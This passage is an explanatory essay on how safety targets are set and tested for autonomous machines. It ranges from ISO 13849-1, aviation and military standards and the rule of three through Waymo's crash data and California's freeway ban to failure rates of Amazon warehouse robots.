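Factory engineers combine some of these judgements in a short decision procedure from ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines the performance levels from a to e. For each hazard, they ask whether the injury would normally heal, whether people are exposed more than once every 15 minutes or for long periods, and whether they could get out of the way. The German accident insurers' research institute explains the procedure in IFA (2017).

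A paper-cutting guillotine gets the worst answer to all three questions. It can amputate fingers, the operator's hands are under the blade throughout the shift, and the blade falls too fast to dodge. Its safety functions therefore need level e. A machine that could cause equally serious harm but moved slowly enough for people to step aside would need level d.

Engineers may lower the required level by one if comparable machines have had few accidents, but never below the level of those machines. Those machines may have had few accidents because their safety functions are strict, so a good record is no reason to weaken those functions.

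IDEC's *Group safety standards / ISO13849-1* lists a range of dangerous failures per hour for each level. At worst, level a allows one failure every 10,000 hours, b every 100,000, c about every 330,000, d every million and e every 10 million. A dangerous failure means the loss of a safety function, such as a door switch that no longer stops the machine. It injures someone only if that person needs the function before staff discover the fault. But if 1,000 robots ran day and night at the limit of level d, one would lose the safety function about every six weeks.

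Aviation's limit is much lower. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, covers failure conditions that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Each must have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause such a condition, however rare it is.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. According to the older European guidance in *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Officials concluded that a new design should have no more than one serious accident caused by system faults per 10 million flight hours. While certifying Concorde, the British authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic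 failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion flight hours. The 100 was a convenient guess, but the FAA considers that the resulting figure has worked well in service alongside the rule against single failures.

The American armed forces use a matrix instead of a single figure. Their system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sorts possible accidents into four degrees of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and five degrees of probability, from frequent to improbable, with a sixth category for hazards that engineers have eliminated. Each combination is rated as a high, serious, medium or low risk. A catastrophic accident counts as a medium risk even if it is improbable. The standard does not forbid any risk outright, but higher risks must be accepted by more senior officials, with the highest going to the top of the acquisition system.

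| Target | What it limits or rates | Unit | A strict value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1 | Dangerous failure of one safety function | Per hour of operation | Level e: less than 1 in 10 million |
| Aviation guidance | One catastrophic failure condition | Per flight hour | About 1 in a billion or less |
| MIL-STD-882E | One hazard, by severity and probability | Over an item's life | "Improbable": less than 1 in a million, on the standard's example scale |

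The meaning of a target depends on its units. A one-in-a-million chance over the life of a drone that flies for ten hours is one in 10 million per hour. Over the life of a truck that runs for 20,000 hours, the same chance is one in 20 billion per hour. Road safety statistics use miles. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which at an average of 30 mph is about one death every three million hours. This rate isn't equivalent to level d, although the numbers are close, because level d refers to lost safety functions, most of which hurt nobody.

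### Broken parts and wrong readings

Engineers can calculate how often an ordinary safety function will fail dangerously from the failure rates of its parts. If three components in a chain each go 30 years on average between dangerous failures, the whole chain averages ten years, or about 88,000 hours. A single chain like this reaches only level a. Adding a second, separate chain and automatic fault checks can raise it several levels.

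The calculation works because parts such as relays fail largely at random. A maker can run 1,000 relays for 1,000 hours to collect a million hours of evidence. If two relays each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being broken when needed, the chance that both are broken is one in a million.

A copy of a neural network on a second computer would normally misread the same image in the same way, so if one copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of overlooking a person, two copies have the same chance, not one in a million. Using different networks helps more, but they may share a weakness if their training data was similar. Automatic fault checks don't help, because a computer that misreads an image this way is still doing exactly what its program specifies.

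Distribution shift can also make misreadings more common in one building than in another, whereas a relay fails at about the same rate in any cool, dry cabinet.

Testing a detector on labelled pictures gives an error rate per picture, which can't be reliably converted into a rate per hour without knowing whether the misses are independent. Suppose the network overlooks a person in one picture in 1,000, and a robot hits someone only after five misses in a row. The chance of that is one in a quadrillion (10^15) if the misses are independent, but one in 1,000 if they all come from a particular crouching worker whom the network overlooks in every picture.

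The FAA's guidance restricts its probabilities to causes that are "statistically controllable", and MIL-STD-882E warns that engineers cannot estimate software reliability the way they estimate hardware reliability. The military standard instead sets how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test each software function. It requires the most analysis and testing when the harm would be severe and the software acts when nobody can intervene. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that Shinde and colleagues call "correct but inadequate". These approaches help engineers look for ways a machine could misread its surroundings, but they do not supply a failure rate.

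### Miles without a death

The remaining way to estimate a rate is to run the machine and count. Suppose a fleet has *r* deaths per mile on average. If deaths occur independently, the chance of none in *n* miles is *e* raised to the power −*rn*. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, because *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. So if *n* miles pass without a death:

*highest rate consistent with the record, at 95% confidence = 3 ÷ n*

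Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it is at least as safe, a driverless fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

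The test requires at least 275 million miles, and only if no one dies. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated that if driverless cars had 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. Less serious events are far more common, so showing 20% fewer reported injuries would take 161 million miles, and 20% fewer reported crashes 65 million.

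The number of test miles needed also depends on the confidence level, and choosing that level is partly a decision about how much uncertainty other people should have to accept. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. At that level, about 64 million miles would be enough, while 99% would take more than 420 million.

The human benchmark is uncertain too. The American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles, so a fleet could finish a long test having matched only an outdated standard. People also fail to report many injuries and crashes, so a company that records every scrape will look worse than human drivers unless analysts correct for the difference.

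The 2016 report concluded that companies could not drive enough miles before release. That remains largely true, but Waymo's fleet has since covered hundreds of millions of miles with the public on board or nearby. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would cover 275 million miles in about 15 months. This much evidence seemed impossible to collect in 2016, but most of it came after the public was already exposed to the risk.

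There is much less data on other machines. California judged the data on driverless tractors insufficient, and armed forces can stage only a few realistic trials of a weapon. Even after thirty trials without an error, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. If Agility's robots had no dangerous failures in their 65,000 hours of operation, that would rule out only rates above about one per 22,000 hours. Demonstrating level d this way would take three million hours, and demonstrating the aviation figure would take three billion. Aircraft makers instead calculate the figure from the aircraft's parts and its redundancy, a method that does not work for a neural network.

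### After a change of software or place

The rule of three assumes that every mile tests the same system in the same conditions. Suppose a fleet covers 275 million miles without a death while using 20 successive versions of its software for equal distances. The newest version has driven 13.75 million miles. On its own, that record rules out only rates above 22 deaths per 100 million miles, 20 times the human rate.

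Miles driven on older software should still count for something, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. They should not count in full, because an update can introduce a fault that was absent from the earlier driving, as a new Waymo release did in August 2025 with the school-bus fault.

Researchers are trying to work out how much of an old version's record a company may still count after an update. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses a cautious form of Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier beliefs with new observations. For example, suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version met a target and 90% confident that the update made nothing worse. If these judgements are independent, then before the new version drives a mile, the assessor can be about 86% confident that it meets the target. The 90% figure is the weak point, because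 it has to come from testing and engineering judgement, and a company has an obvious reason to choose a high number.

Moving to a new place causes the same difficulty. If 1% of the 275 million miles were driven on wet roads at night, the record contains only 2.75 million such miles, enough to rule out only rates above 109 deaths per 100 million miles in those conditions. A company that expanded into a rainy city based on its overall record would have very little evidence about how its cars would drive there.

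Assessors can make this adjustment only if they know where, when and with which software the cars drove. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) concludes that assessors often lack such details, and that this limits the claims a record can support.

### Safety cases

No single test can show that a system is safe enough, so companies can set out all their evidence in a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The UL 4600 standard specifies which topics the argument must cover. Its third edition added driverless trucks, and the standard also applies to machines in mining and agriculture, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of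 Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

A safety case for a robotaxi might start with the claim that the car is acceptably safe in certain districts at up to 35 mph. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the car can stop for a pedestrian who steps out at night. That claim would rest on track tests, road records and assumptions that the cameras are clean, the brakes are good and the map is accurate. Engineers can monitor these assumptions once they are written down. In the Cruise crash, the map had the edge of the lane wrong, and the taxi drove on with a woman underneath it.

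A safety case covers only the hazards its writers list. UL 4600 provides long lists of prompts, but according to its scope statement, which GlobalSpec reproduces, its requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add to the lists. A team paid to argue that its product is safe may also collect supporting evidence and neglect contrary evidence.

Outside checks are fairly weak. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the development team's own experts assess the technical substance, while an independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The assessor can confirm that every claim has evidence attached without judging how convincing that evidence is. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the assessor may even be an employee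 of the company, though Koopman, the standard's principal author, encourages companies to hire an outside firm. Koopman said that only the people in the room know when the assessor signs off. There is no certificate, and the company need not publish the safety case or announce that it meets the standard.

Companies have some reason to keep a full safety case secret, since it would reveal a good deal about how their technology works. But a regulator could read it in confidence. If no regulator does, the public has to trust the company's own judgment of its safety case.

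### Simulation

Much of the evidence in a safety case may come from simulation. Exponent recommends it for testing machines near the limits of what they can handle, and for cranes and mining trucks that would be dangerous to test at full scale. Engineers can also combine simulation with limited road data to estimate how often rare crashes happen. Suppose road records show that another driver cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles, and the car crashes in one in 100,000 simulated cut-ins. The estimate would be about one such crash per billion miles, a rate no fleet could measure directly in a reasonable time.

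However, both inputs have to be right. If real drivers cut in closer than simulated ones and the true crash rate is one in 1,000, the estimate is too low by a factor of 100. More simulation would not reveal this, because it would only measure the same wrong rate more precisely. Similarly, when the rule of three is applied to a billion simulated miles without a death, it puts a tight bound only on the death rate in the simulator. Comparing simulated events with recorded ones helps find such errors, at least for events the fleet has already encountered.

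Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain even with simulation and other methods, and recommended pilot projects and rules that change as evidence accumulates. The size of a pilot affects how many people could die if a new version is unsafe. If the evidence for that version rules out only rates above 22 deaths per 100 million miles, the true rate could be as high as 22. At that rate, 30 cars each driving 200 miles a day would kill about one person every two years, while 3,000 cars would kill about 48 people a year.

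## Roads: strangers bear the risk of each error

Pedestrians, cyclists and road workers bear much of the risk from driverless taxis. They have reason to care both how many people the fleet injures overall and whether its cars keep making mistakes the operator already knows about. In 2026, Waymo's record was very good on injuries but poor on repeated mistakes.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

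By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's data page, their rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates were 0.67 and 3.77.

These rates imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and about 183 injury crashes where they would have had about 1,020. With so few serious crashes, their true rate could be quite different. A fleet that averaged nearly nine over this distance could have had only three by luck, but even nine would be about 85% below the human figure.

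| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. The reduction is larger in San Francisco than in Los Angeles mainly because San Francisco's human benchmark is much higher.

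The gap between Waymo and human drivers also varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo's cars had 15. The gap is much narrower for front-to-rear crashes, at 169 for human drivers and 88 for Waymo. These crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. They include cases where another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, because Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault.

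Kusano and colleagues published an earlier comparison, based on 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo uses the same methods for its current figures, which cover almost five times the distance.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark in four steps:

1. They take police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's cars use, leaving out freeways.
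2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human figure has to do the same.
3. They raise the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of them.
4. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

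The correction in the third step makes Waymo look better, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction.

Crash rates are higher late at night, but the researchers cannot adjust the human benchmark for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Vehicle age seems to explain little of the gap. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent-model cars with human drivers, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general.

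Waymo's cars often travel empty, with nobody inside to injure, but this probably doesn't explain the drop in injury crashes. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

The comparison also leaves out some harms because it counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car. It would not include a taxi making two other drivers swerve into each other, taxis blocking a street and delaying an ambulance, or a taxi passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

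Quartz reported that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The request is fair, but outsiders can check the crash data fairly easily because Waymo publishes its mileage by area and the federal report number of each crash. Near misses would be much harder to check because Waymo does not publish them.

### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have one death or none about one time in five, so even that record would be weak evidence that the fleet was safer. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is only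 a rough guide to city streets.

The serious-injury figure includes deaths, so at most about three of the crashes it counts can have been fatal. The death rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to roughly the human average. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths than human drivers cause, since speeding, drink and distraction are among the main causes of fatal crashes. In a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Crash records from real roads cannot yet confirm the simulation's prediction.

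### Tesla and other fleets

Tesla's published crash rates for its driver-assistance software come from cars with a person at the wheel who is supposed to step in. They measure the software and the driver together, so they can't be compared with Waymo's driverless record.

Other fleets have driven much less. According to a California State Assembly paper, companies with permits logged about 4.2 million miles of driverless testing in the state in the year to November 2025. At Waymo's benchmark rates for human drivers, people would have had about one serious crash and 16 injury crashes over that distance. Even if a single company had driven all those miles without a serious crash, the record would not show that its cars were safer than people. Injury crashes are common enough for a rough comparison, but each company would need to publish its mileage by area, as Waymo does.

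### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's crash comparison doesn't cover freeways, where regulators intervened. The company started offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025.

Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks in Phoenix six times on 11 and 19 April 2026. The company restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In its recall report to NHTSA, the company said the cars had failed to recognise the roadworks, given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The school-bus fault also involved a wrong priority.

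Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, pulling its taxis off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, as SFist (2026) reported. In June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising roadworks, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be inside them. Every driverless car had the software by 29 June.

Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and passengers returned in July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Waymo said the service would include "areas with construction".

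The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reported eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, holding back the traffic behind them. The Waymo car moved onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

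Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to make its cars less likely to encounter closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had coned off (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The department's spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective action.

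Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It kept its taxis running on city streets and continued freeway tests with specialists at the wheel. On 19 November it filed a recall over the closed lanes. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent fix, with the pause on freeway rides as the interim remedy. California will lift its ban when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but has set no date.

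Waymo reported no collision or injury in any of the eleven autumn incidents, but this is weak evidence of safety. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, eleven entries without a collision rule out only a collision risk above about 24% per entry.

### A low average and a repeated error

The crash record and the finding of an imminent hazard can both be right, partly because they concern different roads. But even on the same roads, a low average crash rate could hide a serious recurring error.

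Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and has one serious crash, where human drivers would have had 21. Suppose its cars also enter a closed lane once every million miles, and one in 100 of those entries ends with a car hitting a worker. That adds one serious crash on average. The total rises from one to two, still about 90% below the human figure, so the error barely affects the overall comparison with human drivers.

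The fleet enters closed lanes 100 times, and the few hundred road workers in those lanes bear nearly all of the added risk. Their work could become more dangerous while the roads became safer for almost everyone else. They also rely on cones to keep traffic out, so they have less reason to watch for a car coming from behind.

Whether an error causes harm can also depend on luck, since the same mistake can kill someone standing in the lane or hurt no one if the lane is empty. Regulators who waited for injury figures to rise would not learn about the fault until someone had died.

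### Total harm or repeated failures

One argument for judging a fleet by total harm is that this counts the injuries it prevents. Waymo's rates imply that if human drivers replaced 3,000 driverless cars that each drive 200 miles a day, there would be about 13 more injury crashes a week. Nobody can identify the people who are spared, so officials may give them too little weight compared with a widely shared video of a driverless taxi dodging the police. Waymo also cites a RAND modelling study, which found that releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

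Judging by individual failures can also push companies to make the wrong corrections. Koopman thinks complaints about stalled robotaxis may have had this effect at Cruise.

Counts of failures can mislead too. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, which is more than 400 lifetimes of driving if a person drives 13,000 miles a year for 50 years. Two dozen entries into closed lanes would be far too many for one person, but might be unremarkable over that distance. People also drive into roadworks, and nobody can say whether Waymo's cars do it more often without a human rate and Waymo's freeway mileage. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

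The case for judging Waymo by its repeated failures does not require that comparison. After the May incidents, Waymo identified causes, changed the software, told the public that the service was ready for areas with construction, and then had at least eleven more incidents. This is evidence about how well the company can tell when it has solved a problem, and its safety in every new place depends on that ability. A low crash rate on city streets cannot make up for a weakness in that ability, because the rate covers only conditions the cars have already met.

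Preventing a known failure also usually means giving up less than preventing an unknown one. In November, California kept the benefit of Waymo's cars on city streets while removing the danger on freeways. Some passengers will have switched to human-driven cars for freeway trips, and a few may be injured as a result, but far fewer than if the state had closed the whole service.

Total harm is the better test of whether driverless taxis should be on the road, and on the evidence so far Waymo passes it comfortably on city streets. Repeated failures are more useful for deciding where the cars should drive and how much a regulator should trust the company's next correction. Those failures made the ban reasonable, but it would become hard to defend if Waymo produced good evidence from supervised freeway tests and the state ignored it.

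### How much safer people want the cars to be

Robotaxis that are only as safe as human drivers may not satisfy the public. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis have "gotta be magnitudes safer" if they are to expand (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

Surveys partly support him. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some answered about human drivers and others about self-driving cars. The researchers compared the risks that equal shares of each group accepted, and estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

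On city streets, Waymo has about 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and about 19 times fewer serious ones. This meets the lower standard for injuries but not the hundredfold one, and Waymo's record is too short to tell whether it meets either standard for deaths.

One reason for such demands is that most people think they drive better than average. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that this belief, together with a general distrust of algorithms, left people unwilling to use self-driving cars unless the cars were extremely safe. Someone who believes their own crash risk is half the average would see riding in a self-driving car that is 30% safer than average as 40% more dangerous than driving themselves.

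These surveys came before most people had seen a driverless taxi. Distrust was still common in early 2025, when the motoring association AAA found that 13% of American drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle and about six in ten were afraid to. But Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, so many people in its cities accept the risk as passengers. Their choice and the surveys of would-be riders can't show what risk a road worker would accept.

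### Legal standards

Lawmakers have to turn these attitudes into a standard that a company can meet. Several laws require automated vehicles to drive as well as a good driver instead of an average one.

| Jurisdiction | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Act passed in 2024; the government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027 |
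| UN Regulation 157 | No collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, for Level 3 lane-keeping systems | In force since 2021 in countries that apply it |
| China | As safe as a qualified and attentive human driver, for Levels 3 and 4 | Approved; takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| United States | No federal driving standard yet; the regulator plans tests of specific skills | Early rulemaking as of July 2026 |

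A careful driver is much safer than an average one. Suppose drunk or distracted people drive 10% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 1.9 times that of a careful driver, so a car that only matched the average would be nearly twice as dangerous as the law allows. Waymo's injury record would meet even the careful-driver standard in this example, but the 10% is invented. Waymo explains that it cannot build a real crash benchmark for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road.

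UN Regulation 157 avoids this difficulty by modelling the good driver. Its guidance on cut-ins, where another car moves into the lane ahead, gives that driver 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in those 1.15 seconds. If the model driver could have avoided the collision, the automated system should avoid it too. Engineers can test this precisely, but the test covers reactions to other vehicles, so it would not reveal that a car gives closed lanes too low a priority. The UN's vehicle regulators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, with a vote scheduled for June 2026.

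Britain's Automated Vehicles Act comes closest to combining the two ways of judging a fleet. The government must write its safety principles so that self-driving vehicles match the safety of careful and competent drivers and Britain's roads become safer overall. The risk of a vehicle committing traffic offences must also be acceptably low. Under that rule, a car that kept entering closed lanes could fail even if it never hit anyone.

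China's standard is the country's first mandatory one for Level 3 and 4 vehicles. According to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), systems must avoid unnecessary risks to passengers and other road users. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over, and carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond.

In the United States, NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency planned to start by asking for public comment and to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency is also removing rules written for human drivers, and has proposed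 dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that people will never drive.

A skills test could include a coned-off freeway lane, which would address Waymo's problem more directly than comparing the car with an average or careful driver. But companies could train their software to pass the published tests, and a car that stays behind one row of cones may not recognise the next layout. The tests would need to vary, and a pass would need to count for less once cars failed the same task on the road. Until the federal rules exist, the main checks on American fleets are recalls, which come after a fault appears, and state permits such as the one California restricted.

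## Warehouses and farms: most errors cost goods or crops, a few injure people

The owner of a warehouse or farm can largely decide who comes near a machine, whereas a taxi company can't control who crosses the road in front of its cars. The owner can fence off the area where robots work, or let people in and keep the robots slow. As long as either measure is in place, a robot's mistakes mostly damage goods or crops, and owners tolerate far more mistakes than a road regulator would.

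### Failed picks and dropped items

Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots. Most carry shelves to workers, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), and the company planned to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026. The arms grip individual parcels and products, which is harder than carrying shelves, and Amazon's researchers have published figures on how often the arms fail.

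A robotic arm called Robin lifts parcels off a conveyor with suction cups and puts each one on a mobile robot. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing where to grip, with a million picks for each, in test cells that resembled Robin's. The older method missed 2.23% of picks. The newer one, which adjusted the position of the suction cups before each pick, missed 1.80%, but it lifted several parcels at once slightly more often, in 0.89% of picks compared with 0.84%.

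After a missed pick, the parcel usually stays on the conveyor and the arm tries again. If the parcel falls outside the conveyor, somebody has to fetch it, and it may block the cell until they do. The Robin fleet sorts several million packages a day, according to *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023). At three million picks a day, a miss rate of 1.8% would mean 54,000 missed picks.

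Loose products are harder to grip than parcels. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) uses picks recorded at a working industrial site, where about one in 12 failed. Some of the products were round, soft or transparent, and a bad grip could tear the packaging.

*Stow* (2025) gives a more detailed breakdown for a robot that pushes products into crowded fabric shelves. Human observers classified 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

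| Outcome | Share of attempts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.9% | None |
| Item not inserted, but still in the gripper | 9.3% | The robot loses about 20 seconds and the item waits for another attempt |
| Item fell to the floor | 3.8% | A person has to pick it up |
| Other fault, such as an item hanging out of the shelf | 0.8% | It may cause trouble when the shelf moves |
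| Damage to an item | 0.2% | The product may be unsaleable |

The robot failed on one attempt in seven but stored 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stored 243.

Because an error would probably do no worse than drop or tear a product, the robot's designers could take risks that would be unacceptable in a car. The shelves have elastic bands across the front, which the robot has to part before it inserts an item. When the robot detected that a band was still in the way, it carried on, because 60% of those attempts succeeded and finishing one took only a few seconds. The software also explored while working on a commercial site, relaxing its margins or choosing a method at random up to 5% of the time to gather training data.

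Warehouse robots can also decline a task. BTW Media describes a trial of Vulcan Pick, an Amazon arm that takes items out of crowded shelves. The arm succeeded in 90.9% of the extractions it attempted, but completed only 71.5% of the requests it received (4,690 of 6,561). In most of the other cases, the software found no workable way to grip the item and passed the request to a person at another station. Refusing a task does little harm in a warehouse, whereas a self-driving taxi that refused to proceed at a fifth of junctions would block the street.

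### What one failure costs

Suppose a failed insertion wastes 10 cents of robot time, a dropped item costs $1 in a worker's time and a damaged product costs $20. At the rates in *Stow*, failures would then cost about 10 cents per attempt, made up of 1 cent for failed insertions, 4 cents for drops and 5 cents for damage. Damage would cost more in total than drops, even though drops happen 15 times as often.

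These prices are invented, but *Stow* similarly concludes that such a robot is commercially viable only if damage is very rare. Items hitting the floor caused more than a quarter of the damage. Another 14% was to books, whose pages folded back when they caught on a neighbouring item, and 10% came from a gripper that squeezed light boxes as hard as heavy ones.

At the same prices, a $100,000 broken leg would cost as much as the failures in about a million attempts, so an owner can tolerate dropped toys only if the robot almost never hits anyone.

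### When people enter the robots' area

Amazon's shelf-carrying robots run on restricted floors that people normally stay off. According to a 2019 MIT project cited by BTW Media, when a product falls, something spills or a robot breaks down, staff may have to close an area much larger than the obstruction before anyone can go in safely. The closure blocks other robots' routes and leaves workers at the stations waiting. Even minor errors therefore give people a reason to enter the floor, and managers are tempted to keep each closure small and short because it delays work.

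Older industrial robots have killed people who came within their range. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces from 1992 to 2017. The robot struck the worker in 78% of them, and some happened during maintenance. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a 1984 death in which a robot trapped a man against a steel safety bar. He had 15 years' experience in die casting but had taken a one-week robotics course only three weeks earlier.

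Injuries are more common than deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

Layne's count of fewer than two deaths a year in a country the size of America suggests that fences and locked gates work well. But 83% of those deaths involved robots fixed in place, as most robots were at the time, so the figures are a poor guide to mobile robots that share an aisle with people and rely on low speed and good detection instead of a fence.

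Owners can also easily give up low speed to move more goods. Doubling a 400 kg robot's speed from 1.5 to 3 metres a second quadruples its kinetic energy, from 450 to 1,800 joules, and its braking distance. The robot then has to keep farther from people, and the aisle may be too short for that. A humanoid robot can be dangerous even when standing still, because it may fall on someone if its power fails.

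### Injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses

Warehouse robots can also lead to injuries without touching anyone. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that robots at Amazon's warehouses were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often led to lighter duties but not absence.

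The data covered more than 140 American warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. The catalogue entry for the 2023 working paper by Burtch and colleagues lists a difference-in-differences-in-differences design. The basic version compares the change in injuries at one group of sites with the change at another, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. A third comparison tests whether the gap is wider where the suspected cause is stronger. This is better than comparing two averages, but Amazon did not assign robots to warehouses at random, so other differences between the sites could still explain part of the result.

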